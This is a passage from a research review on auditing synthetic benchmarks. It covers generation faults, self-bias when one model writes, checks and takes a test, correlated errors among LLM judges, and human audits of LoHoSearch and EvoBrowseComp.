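Ballı read twenty of the items and found no usable wrong answer among them. In the full audit, 81% of DeepSeek's wrong answers began with a cut-off conversational opening. Another 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, so a judge could only guess between the two, and the other 6.8% were fragments.

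Ballı raised the generation limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out conversational openings. The table shows what changed on DeepSeek's Turkish items.

| | Five-token limit | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid wrong answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of wrong answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM, selection accuracy | 61% | 100% |
| GLM, factual accuracy | 84.5% | 99% |

The paper is inconsistent about what the 61% measures. Its methods section defines "selection" as how often a judge gives the same verdict when the labels A and B become 1 and 2, but its results section treats the figure as the share of correct choices. The fault lowered GLM's factual accuracy, which the paper consistently defines as the share of correct choices, by about 15 points, compared with 39 points for selection.

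The corrected items also can't show that GLM is equally good in both languages. GLM got nearly all of them right, so they may be too easy to reveal a gap of a few points, though they do rule out a gap close to the original 32 points.

A larger sample could not expose the fault because every new item had it too. Swapping in Gemini correctly showed that the problem was in DeepSeek's items, but Ballı misinterpreted the result. Ballı had also noticed that DeepSeek's wrong answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but took this to mean that very short answers are harder for a weaker judge. The paper's claim that no aggregate check exposed the fault is a little too strong, because the difference in average length pointed to it. Ballı recognized the fault only after reading the text.

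A panel would have made the fault harder to notice, because the majority vote of the three judges picked the correct answer 96.2% of the time on the faulty items. Someone who saw only that figure would have had little reason to inspect the data, although none of the wrong answers was usable.

The fault also distorted a preference for bulleted answers that seems to be real. Ballı showed judges the same correct answer with and without a bullet point in front of it. In Turkish, DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when answers were one or two words long and 81% of the time when they were 16 words or longer. GLM's rate fell from 89% to 65%. The long answers came from Gemini and the short ones from DeepSeek, so differences in writing style may explain part of the change.

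### Which faults code can find

Ballı argues that the fault survived so long because DeepSeek wrote its wrong answers freely, which left the items without an oracle.

To show that an oracle would catch a similar fault, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and ran a program to replace the first number in each. The program skipped sentences at random, 20 in all. Comparing each sentence with its original correctly identified all 50 as changed or unchanged, without a model or a human reader.

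This outcome was certain in advance because a skipped replacement leaves two identical sentences. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that repeated the correct one, even though DeepSeek wrote them freely. A minimum length would have caught most of the others, and many model interfaces report when a reply stops at the token limit. Code can therefore find crude faults in free text once somebody thinks to look for them, but the builder needs a person or a model to tell whether a fluent, complete answer is wrong.

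An oracle for derived items is also limited, because it confirms that the change took place but not that the item is good. For example, replacing "more than 300 people" with "more than 290 people" leaves a true sentence true. Ballı also accepts that wrong answers generated by rules may sound unnatural and cover only the kinds of error the programmer thought of.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 freely written items in full for every combination of writing model, language and prompt before calculating any results. Researchers should also report the average length, the share of wrong answers that copy the correct one, and the share that are fragments. If about 10% or more of the items in one combination are broken, they should fix or exclude that combination.

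This protocol takes little work and suits faults that affect many items. By the sampling formula given earlier, a sample of 15 items will almost certainly include at least one faulty item if 30% of the set is faulty. If only 5% is faulty, the chance is 54%, so finding no faults in 15 items would not show that a benchmark is nearly free of errors.

### How far one case generalizes

Ballı examined one pipeline with one fault, so the study can't show how common such faults are. Ballı also did not apply the reading protocol to the English items. ChatGPT wrote and filtered the wrong answers in *HaluEval*, and the benchmark's paper warns that these answers still need quality control.

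*HalluSAE* (2026) labeled 1,876 samples from that benchmark with GPT-4o, had experts review them, and removed 76 (4%) as ambiguous, for reasons such as a missing unit or an answer of "China" where "Beijing" was expected. This is only a partial check, but it gives no sign of a fault as large as the Turkish one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length is related to hallucination in the same benchmark, so a judge might score well on the English items partly by favoring answers of a certain length.

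The pipeline in *X-Coder* (2026) creates programming tasks, has models write solutions, and uses a vote among them to set the expected output of each test. People found errors in 12.7% of the chosen solutions and 12.7% of the expected outputs. According to the paper, a mistake shared by several models can survive the vote. The audit covered the data before the pipeline's final filtering by code, so the finished dataset should contain fewer of these errors.

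### Adding checks to a benchmark generator

The fault in Ballı's work was accidental, but Yuan and colleagues deliberately added checks to BenchMaker one at a time. In their main experiments, GPT-4o mini writes each question, then a rationale (a worked explanation), then the answer key. The researchers added two checks for wrong keys.

In stepwise self-correction, the model checks each part of an item as it writes and starts again if it finds a mistake. An earlier version had the model review the whole item at the end, which helped slightly in mathematics but hardly at all in language understanding.

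In conflict-guided contrastive discrimination, the model answers a question it has written several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the rationales for the two answers and chooses one. This may change the key, but the check doesn't discard the question. The team preferred this method because models have difficulty judging their own earlier answers to hard questions and tend to be more accurate when comparing two answers than when rating one.

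The table shows results for mathematics, with each row adding to the one above. The correctness score comes from o3-mini and is scaled so that MATH, the human-written benchmark, scores 1. The last column shows how closely the scores of 21 models on the generated test tracked their scores on MATH.

| Version | Label correctness | Model errors on hardest items | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
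| Direct prompt | 0.692 | 57.0% | 0.654 |
| Plus selection for variety | 0.660 | 54.8% | 0.780 |
| Plus stepwise self-correction | 0.928 | 48.1% | 0.792 |
| Plus contrastive discrimination | 0.987 | 43.4% | 0.851 |
| Full BenchMaker | 0.922 | 65.0% | 0.931 |

Stepwise self-correction produced the largest gain in label correctness, but the tested models also made fewer errors on the hardest questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong answer keys had made the models look worse than they were. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that restarting whenever the generator detects a mistake replaces difficult questions with easier ones, because the generator makes fewer mistakes on those.

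Contrastive discrimination changes the answer keys but not the questions, so its effect is less likely to come from a shift to easier questions. But it could sometimes replace a correct key with a common wrong answer, which would make tested models that share the mistake appear more accurate. The rise in correlation with MATH, from 0.792 to 0.851, suggests that most of the changes were improvements.

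The full version adds steps that make questions harder and more varied. Its label correctness is lower than before these steps were added, but its correlation with MATH is higher. Correct but easy questions may separate models poorly, so a builder could reasonably accept a few more wrong answer keys to get harder questions, unless the wrong keys favored particular models.

These correctness scores are a judge's ratings, not the percentage of answer keys that were correct. The manual review of 80 items described earlier did not compare the intermediate versions. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) has a similar weakness. It added validation steps one at a time to a pipeline for multiple-choice questions, but used Gemini instead of human raters because the full comparison would have been too much work. After one added step, agreement between Gemini and the small model Phi-2 on whether questions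 matched their learning objectives rose from 59% to 61%. The increase was statistically significant but small, and could reflect errors the two models share.

### Adjusting for the length of a judge's rationale

Yuan and colleagues also corrected their scores for a bias described earlier, in which o3-mini rated MATH answer keys slightly lower when its own rationale was longer (a correlation of about −0.11). A second judge model showed the same pattern.

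To remove the bias, the team fitted a regression:

score = generator effect + b × length of the judge's rationale + constant

The generator effect is the part of the score that remains after adjusting for rationale length, and the constant sets the human-written benchmark to 1. Suppose one generator's items score 0.80 with 500-word rationales, and another's score 0.84 with 300-word rationales. If each extra 100 words lowers the score by 0.02, length explains the whole difference and the two generators have the same generator effect.

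Estimating b requires data on individual items or repeated runs. The paper's description suggests that it used a single average for each generator, and any value of b would fit those averages equally well.

The adjustment could also remove evidence of real faults. A judge that finds a mistake may need more words to explain it, so in a set with many wrong keys, the faults themselves could make rationales longer. Adjusting for length would then make a poor generator look better. MATH can't be used to test this if all its keys are right. The bias is small, since a correlation of −0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores.

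### Requiring more judges to agree

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of judges in *Learning What to Fail On*. They generated pairs of sentences to improve RoBERTa, a small model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected the pairs that RoBERTa misclassified, then used a pair for training only if every judge confirmed its intended label.

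| Judges that had to agree | Pairs kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B | 9,312 | 91.49% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4 | 6,438 | 92.13% |

The paper states that it measured accuracy "on the remaining items", and *VAULT* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, has the same table and wording. If that description were right, accuracy might have risen only because the pairs on which all judges agree are easier to classify.

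The 92.13% figure also appears in the paper's main results, as the retrained classifier's accuracy on the test set of SNLI, a human-labeled collection of sentence pairs. That test set has about 10,000 pairs, fewer than the 16,147 that passed one judge. The accuracies are therefore almost certainly scores on the same fixed test after training on the pairs that were kept. The test did not become easier as judges were added, but the training data changed in size and difficulty as well as in label quality.

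The main results also include training on unchecked pairs, with no judge. In the setting that produced 92.13%, this gave 91.55%, slightly better than using one judge or two. The team repeated the experiment with three much smaller judges and reached only 90.96% when all three had to agree. The paper concludes that even a single small judge brings substantial gains. It does improve on the original classifier, which scored 88.48%, but training on unchecked pairs improved on it more.

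In Kazoom and colleagues' best setting, removing all three judges lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on SNLI and by about 2 points on two other tests. In other settings, the loss was sometimes less than 0.1 points. A weak judge could make training data worse by rejecting many sound, difficult pairs while missing wrong labels. Chance variation between training runs might also explain some of the differences, since they are small. Kazoom and colleagues did not have people label samples from each version of the training data, so we can't tell from their results how many wrong labels each additional judge removed.

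### Human labels before and after a check

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) did collect such labels. Its dataset tests models that score the work of AI agents. Each item is a pair of records of an agent handling the same task, such as rebooking a flight. A hidden instruction tells the agent to do better in one record than in the other on a quality such as friendliness, and that record is labeled better. The agent may not follow the instruction, so two judges in turn compare the records, and the pipeline drops the pair if either judge prefers the record labeled worse.

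Six people, in two groups of three, compared 150 pairs without any filtering. The paper reports how often their majority verdict matched the label at each stage, which gives these counts:

| Checks applied | Pairs left | Label matches people | Label differs | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| Nemotron | 114 | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
| Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b | 104 | 88 | 16 | 84.6% |

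If the human majority is right, Nemotron kept 87% of the correctly labeled pairs and rejected 55% of the mislabeled ones. Of the pairs Nemotron kept, gpt-oss-120b kept 92% of the correctly labeled ones and rejected only 2 of the 18 mislabeled ones (11%), about the same result as discarding a tenth of the pairs at random.

The numbers are small, but gpt-oss-120b probably missed many of the same faults as Nemotron. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests that stronger judges would not necessarily solve this problem. On one set of comparisons, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

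Chang and colleagues also checked whether filtering had left only easy pairs. People rated their confidence in each comparison from 0 to 2, and the average rose by only 0.02 after filtering. The better label accuracy therefore doesn't seem to come from removing pairs that people found difficult. The remaining pairs may still be easier for models, because two models had already ranked all of them as intended.

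The human check covered only first attempts. When the judges rejected a pair, the pipeline generated new records with the same instructions, up to two more times. These retries supplied 230 of the final 1,000 pairs. The judges passed 68% of first attempts, 45% of second attempts and 36% of third attempts, so the later attempts probably contained more wrong labels.

On first attempts, the two judges together kept 80% of correctly labeled pairs and rejected 60% of incorrectly labeled ones. If those rates also held on second attempts, about three-quarters of the pairs kept from that round would have wrong labels, by a rough estimate using the Rogan–Gladen correction. The rates must have changed somewhat, because they would imply a third-round pass rate of at least 40%, which is higher than the actual rate. Still, the 84.6% accuracy may be too high for the dataset as a whole, and a separate human-checked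 sample of the retries would show whether it is.

Audits in other projects give only part of this information. In *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025), five specialists accepted 14 of 15 questions that a model had approved. They also examined 20 rejected questions and found a fault in the criterion for unsupported vocabulary. The model had rejected four questions on that criterion, and the specialists disagreed with three of those rejections, in which it had objected to details such as a patient's age or sex. An audit of accepted questions alone would not have revealed this fault, which a builder could fix without changing the rest of the check.

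*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested a judge that scores whether a text expresses the opinions in its labels. On human-written data, people agreed with 88% of the labels that the judge accepted. On the synthetic texts, the share of labels that people confirmed rose steadily with the judge's score. A builder could therefore get cleaner labels by raising the score threshold, but would have to discard more texts.

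Verifying solutions can improve training results even when many errors remain in the data. In *X-Coder*, a model trained on 64,000 verified solutions scored 53.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 47.0% for one trained on the same number of unverified solutions. Yet people found errors in 12.7% of the verified solutions they examined.

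## Experiments in which one model writes, checks and takes the test

Suppose a model writes a question asking how many positive divisors 36 has and stores 8 as the answer key. The right answer is 9, but the model counted the divisors in pairs and left out 6, which pairs with itself. If the same model checks the key by solving the question again, it may well leave out 6 again and pass the item. When it takes the test, it answers 8 and gets a point, while a better model that answers 9 loses one. Any other judge that tends to make this mistake will also pass the item, and any other tested model that tends to make it will also gain the point.

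In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. On average, the models passed 71% of their wrong answers. The team also gave each model the wrong answers of all six without saying which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard each wrong answer was to fault. Every model was still more likely to pass its own errors than the others', with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that passed half of the other models' errors would pass about 70% to 90% of its own.

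Hiding the answer and having the model solve the question again did not help much, because the model gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Pipelines that check an answer key by having the model that wrote the question solve it again could therefore miss many wrong keys.

A narrower check did somewhat better. The model looked for one visible detail that would separate the answer from a rival, without knowing which answer the detail supported. It withdrew 24% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12% of the rightly accepted ones. By the paper's counts, this would have reduced the share of wrong answers among those accepted only from about 57% to 54%. Medical images are a hard case, and five models passed wrong answers less often on general image questions, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

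### The writer's advantage on its own test

Some of the researchers behind BenchMaker later used it to measure self-bias. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compare a model's score on its own test with its score on a human-written one. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so they first divide each score by the average score of a group of reference models:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

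self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test

For example, a model that scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, has a relative score of 1.2. If it scores 77% on a human-written test where the reference models also average 70%, its relative score there is 1.1. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.1.

Seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) each generated a test and took all seven tests. The human-written tests were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about seven and four percentage points respectively if the reference models average 70%.

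Some models did worse than expected on every generated test, including tests written by other models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination: these models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, which raised their scores on those questions. Contamination makes any single model's self-bias hard to interpret, but its effect should largely cancel in the average. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any test average exactly 1, and contamination that raises one model's relative score lowers the others' by the same total.

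The team then changed one part of a test at a time to find out where the advantage came from.

| Possible source | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A paraphrase of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topic | Its own questions, with outside wording and labels | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Answer keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

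Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In mathematics the three effects add up to 0.137, a third more than the self-bias of 0.103 measured on complete tests, so these percentages are not exact shares of the self-bias. One possible reason for the difference is that models mislabel more of the human-written questions than of their own, which would exaggerate the effect of labels.

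The measured topic effect also depends on OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrote and labeled the questions because doing so by hand would have taken too long. If o3-mini made some of the same mistakes as the model under test, part of the apparent topic effect would come from wrong labels. Wrong labels still have by far the largest effect in both subjects, and that effect was measured without o3-mini.

### Combining several writers

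*SILENCER* is also the name of the team's method for reducing self-bias, which has four parts:

- **Shared attributes.** Each generator normally draws up its own list of topics and other attributes to vary. Here it sees every generator's list and merges them.
- **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- **Label calibration.** All the generators answer each question, and the one that wrote it compares their reasoning with its own before settling on a key.
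- **Weighted ensemble.** The final test draws questions from every generator, with more from those whose tests rank models in much the same way as the combined test does.

The table shows the results of using these parts with BenchMaker. The starting values differ from the averages above because the team used a larger reference group and repeated the calculation with many randomly selected sets of models.

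| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation with MATH | Self-bias, language | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| With label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.830 | 0.058 | 0.706 |
| With the first three parts | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| Plus an equal mix of all tests | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| Plus weighting | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

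The average correlation with human-written benchmarks, over three subjects and two generation methods, rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens.

Label calibration alone removed only 8% of the bias in mathematics, which is surprising if wrong labels cause most of that bias. It probably removed so little because it corrected few labels. According to o3-mini, calibration raised label accuracy from 87.7% to 89.2%, which left about seven in eight of the wrong labels in place. The generator that made the mistake still decided the final label, and the other generators may have made the same mistake.

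Most of the improvement came from mixing the tests, largely because each model then wrote a smaller share of the questions it answered. With seven equal contributors, that share was a seventh. This dilution alone would reduce the self-bias of 0.100 to 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven, and the team measured 0.031 and 0.008. Mixing does not correct wrong answer keys, so a model that answers those questions correctly still loses points, and a mistake that most of the generators share still benefits every model that makes it.

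The weighting has a related weakness because it rewards agreement with the majority. Generators with less self-bias did receive more weight in these experiments, but if most generators shared a fault, the weighting would favor their tests over a sounder test that ranked the models differently.

### Writing the test and judging the answers

Mathematics questions have answer keys, but a translation needs somebody to judge its quality, and the model that wrote the test often does this as well. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the two roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages in which the three models still differ noticeably in quality. There were three arrangements, each with 200 texts per language:

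- A model wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations, assessed the results.
- People had written the texts, and a model judged the translations.
- One model wrote the texts and judged the translations.

The team converted all scores to ranks from first to third. Self-bias is a model's rank on its own test or under its own judging, minus its average rank when the other two models fill that role. A negative number means the model ranked better on its own test or under its own judging.

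| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The paper concludes that the biases from writing and judging compound. All three models showed more self-bias when they did both than when they only wrote, but only Claude showed clearly more than when it only judged. The judging figures come from a separate breakdown that may cover different languages, so small differences between the rows mean little, but judging seems to be the larger problem here.

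The combined bias was large enough to change the rankings. Each model came first when it both wrote the test and scored the answers. Claude came first in its own ranking and last in the other two. The experiment can't establish which model was best, because the average of the other two models' scores is only a proxy for true quality, and both could have underrated Claude. The effect of writing the test is better supported, because MetricX-QE is unrelated to the three models.

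When a model only writes the texts to be translated, it supplies no answer key, so its advantage must come from the texts themselves. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating the same phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. When the team kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, the self-bias from writing the texts shrank for all three models, and Claude's disappeared. Self-bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara.

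The team found a similar pattern with open-ended requests like those in Chatbot Arena, and described self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about as favorably in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22), so using a widely used language does not always reduce self-bias.

The three models gave much more similar rankings of weaker models. All three put Gemma 3 27B first, a Mistral model second and Qwen3-32B third. Self-bias mostly matters when the model that wrote the test is compared with models of similar quality, as it would be near the top of a leaderboard.

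### Replacing the writer

The most direct test of self-bias is to rebuild a benchmark with a different model as the writer and change nothing else. *RankJudge* reports such a test. Each item is a pair of conversations, one with a planted flaw, and the tested model has to identify which conversation has the flaw, which turn it is in and what type it is. GPT-5.5 wrote the published version and came second among 21 models. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

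The second version had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Both models still moved several places in the direction expected from self-bias. A separate model had checked every pair for the intended flaw, but this did not remove the writer's advantage. The benchmark may still be useful for comparing the other 19 models.

*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) reports the opposite result from a similar test. Its questions are about invented patient records, which Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote from a graph of clinical facts. When GPT 5.3 rewrote the records from the same graph, the ranking of four tested models hardly changed, and GPT 5.3 did worse on its own version. The results may differ from those of *RankJudge* because *Synthetic Hospital* takes its answers from the graph, so a writing model can't put its own mistakes into the answer key. The key in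 *RankJudge* records what the writer was told to do, and it is right only if the writer did so in a way that others would recognize.

Other benchmark builders also limit what the writing model controls. In *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about video from body-worn cameras, Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, and fixed rules derive the answers from existing annotations. Gemini is also one of the tested models. The pipeline drops any question that Gemini and at least one other model answer correctly without the video, which could put Gemini at a slight disadvantage because it removes questions Gemini can guess.

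Without such a replacement, self-bias is easy to confuse with differences in difficulty. Chang and colleagues tested three models that had helped produce the agent records in *PADMÉ*, two of which had also filtered the records. Compared with their accuracy on other models' records, one model was 9.1 points more accurate on its own, one was 0.6 points less accurate and one was 15.7 points less accurate. The team attributes most of these gaps to some models' records being harder to compare than others. The figures therefore show no clear self-bias, but they don't rule out a moderate amount.

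### Mistakes that different models share

A builder could respond to these results by having one company's model write the items and another's check them. This helps less if the two models make similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 models, also estimated how much more often two models give the same wrong answer when they come from the same company. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only two percentage points, compared with seven on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a much larger effect on HELM, where the rate rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

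Models from different companies can also share an undisclosed origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at the link with accuracy. Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the team's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

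CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For two models each 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is about 65%, because both are right 64% of the time and they share a wrong answer about 1% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, not just its final choice.

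The team compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study used open models from 2024 or earlier, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found correlated errors in three leading 2026 models, which suggests that strong models still share many mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions from MMLU-Pro correctly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). After the team adjusted for accuracy, every judge still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. This is only a correlation,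 because nobody has changed a model's similarity to a judge while keeping its ability the same. A judge that checks answer keys from memory does much the same task, so it would probably also be lenient toward keys written by a model that resembles it.

Training one model on another's responses can make the two resemble each other, even if they would otherwise differ. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used the same three as judges. Their leakage score measures how much better a trained model does with the judge that wrote its training data. For example, if a model wins 60% of comparisons according to that judge and 40% according to another, the average is 50%, and its win rate with the related judge is 20% above that. The score for a pair of trained models is the mean of their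 two figures.

For Mistral 7B trained on GPT-4o and Gemini data, the score was 23.6%. It was 19.3% when the model that wrote the data had been trained on the judge's responses, 8.9% when the writer and the judge were from the same series, and 2.8% when they were from different series of one family. So a judge can favor a model even if it didn't write that model's training data, and the effect weakens as the writer and the judge become less closely related.

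The score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. Because the score measures only the difference between two judges, this could mean either that neither judge was biased or that both had the same bias. If both favored the same features in a response, each would favor the two trained models equally, and the score would still be zero.

### Whether a judge from another company is independent enough

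The best evidence for using another company's model as the judge comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), who tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured "verifier gain", which is the share of correct answers among those a judge accepts minus the share among all answers before checking. In a pipeline that checks answer keys, verifier gain is how much the check reduces the share of faulty keys.

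The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within a model family and largest between families. It also shrank as the solver's answers became more similar to the judge's. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

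Part of the difference in gain may arise simply because a strong model's own answers contain few errors to remove, while the other families include weaker models that make more. Lu and colleagues also found that the newer Qwen3 models had already checked their work while solving in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Another check by the same model would then find few remaining errors.

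Measurements from 2026 suggest that using judges from different companies often does little to make their errors independent. Kohli tested nine judges and found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. *SynthAVE* found a larger gap between same-company and different-company pairs when judges labeled shopping data, so the benefit of using different families probably depends on the task.

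The usual argument for a mixed panel is that models have different quirks, which a vote can cancel out. Kohli's figures partly support this. On one set of sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a builder without human labels can't tell which judge is best, so a mixed panel is a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad one.

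A mixed panel is also likely to be better than repeated votes from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth about 1.04 independent votes. MiniMax judges had lower correlations, around 0.7. Panels that mixed model families still did worse than independent voters would have, perhaps because all the judges had the same prompt.

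Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges share errors with both Jev and the second classifier in their study, Perplexity's Decider. On Decider's most confident errors, judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were unrelated. One possible reason is that Perplexity built Decider on a Qwen model, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. A pipeline with a Qwen writer, an OpenAI judge and Decider as a second judge would appear to use three companies' models, but the models' errors might have common sources.

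A dataset builder needs to know how much the judge's mistakes overlap with the writer's, which most of these panel studies did not measure. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that almost any other model is better at judging a writer's errors than the writer itself. To choose among the other models, a builder could collect some of the writer's known errors and compare how many each candidate catches. The sample would need to include errors that people found without a model's help, because the errors a judge has flagged are ones that models can catch.

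## Human audits of finished synthetic benchmarks

Human auditors estimate a pipeline's overall residual error rate by reading items that have passed every automated check and counting the faulty ones. The estimate covers only the faults the auditors looked for and could recognize, and teams have given their auditors very different tasks.

### LoHoSearch

Zhao and colleagues built the 544 questions in LoHoSearch from a graph of about 7.6 million Wikipedia pages joined by 265 million hyperlinks. Each page is an entity, and Wikidata supplies its type, such as "album". For about half of the questions, a program picks a little-known page as the answer and selects three pages that the answer links to. No other page of the answer's type may link to all three, but for each pair of them, at least one other page of that type must link to both, so that a solver needs all three. The program then identifies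 each of the three pages through one or two of its other links. The other questions use denser networks of up to ten pages, and the program checks the whole graph for any other set of pages with the same types and links.

DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each link into a disguised description, writes the question, and runs the checks described earlier on the clues, the wording and the answer. Search agents then check uniqueness again, a difficulty filter removes the easier questions, and professional annotators read every remaining question.

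Of the 556 questions that had passed every automated check, the annotators accepted 420 (75.5%) as written, reworded 124 (22.3%) and dropped 12 (2.2%). These counts are inferred from the reported percentages and the final total of 544 questions. About a quarter of the questions still needed a change, though few were beyond repair. Zhao and colleagues see these results as a sign of high quality.

Some of the rewording only improved the style. Annotators also removed qualifiers they considered redundant, which can make additional answers correct. If an annotator cut "that opened in the early 1960s" from the Korvald question, the question would also fit a student of Lammers who won the same medal in those years but built a footbridge in 1970.

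The annotators found it much harder to confirm that each question had only one answer. They could do so for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, about 159 questions, they searched thoroughly and found no second answer but could not rule one out. Most of these questions may well have only one answer, since several search agents had also failed to find another, but the audit can't establish how many do.

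The program had already established that each answer was unique in the graph, but a question could still have other correct answers. The program can miss a rival answer whose links are not in the graph, either because the rival has no Wikipedia page or because its page mentions the relevant person without a link. It tests the links rather than the vaguer wording of the question, so it can miss a rival that fits only the wording. It also compares only entities of the same Wikidata type, so it could miss a compilation album if Wikidata lists the answer simply as an album.

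One published question asks for an album that includes singles from an earlier album by a group formed on a television talent show, a track by a writer who shares a name with an award winner, and tracks by a producer who studied a subject that the question describes only by its methods. The answer is *The Best of No Angels*. A second compilation of the group's songs could also meet all three conditions, and the program would detect it only if that album had a page with the right links.

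### EvoBrowseComp

Wang and colleagues built EvoBrowseComp with a pipeline designed to run without people, so nobody reviews each item before it enters the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays three roles. In the first, it searches the web from a starting entity, records evidence as short statements with their source pages, and writes a question from them. In the second, it discards statements that are poorly supported or too well known. In the third, it breaks the question into logical steps, looks for redundant parts and shortcuts, and suggests what to add. This cycle runs at least five times. DeepSeek-V3.2 then checks the wording, and six models attempt each question three times to test its difficulty and uniqueness.

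Two of the authors audited 400 of the 800 finished items, half in English and half in Chinese. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

| What the auditors checked | Items that passed |
|---|---|
| Every statement in the evidence list agrees with its source page | 94.2% |
| The question is consistent with the evidence and unambiguous | 90.8% |
| The answer follows from the evidence | 100% |
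| All three | 87.8% |

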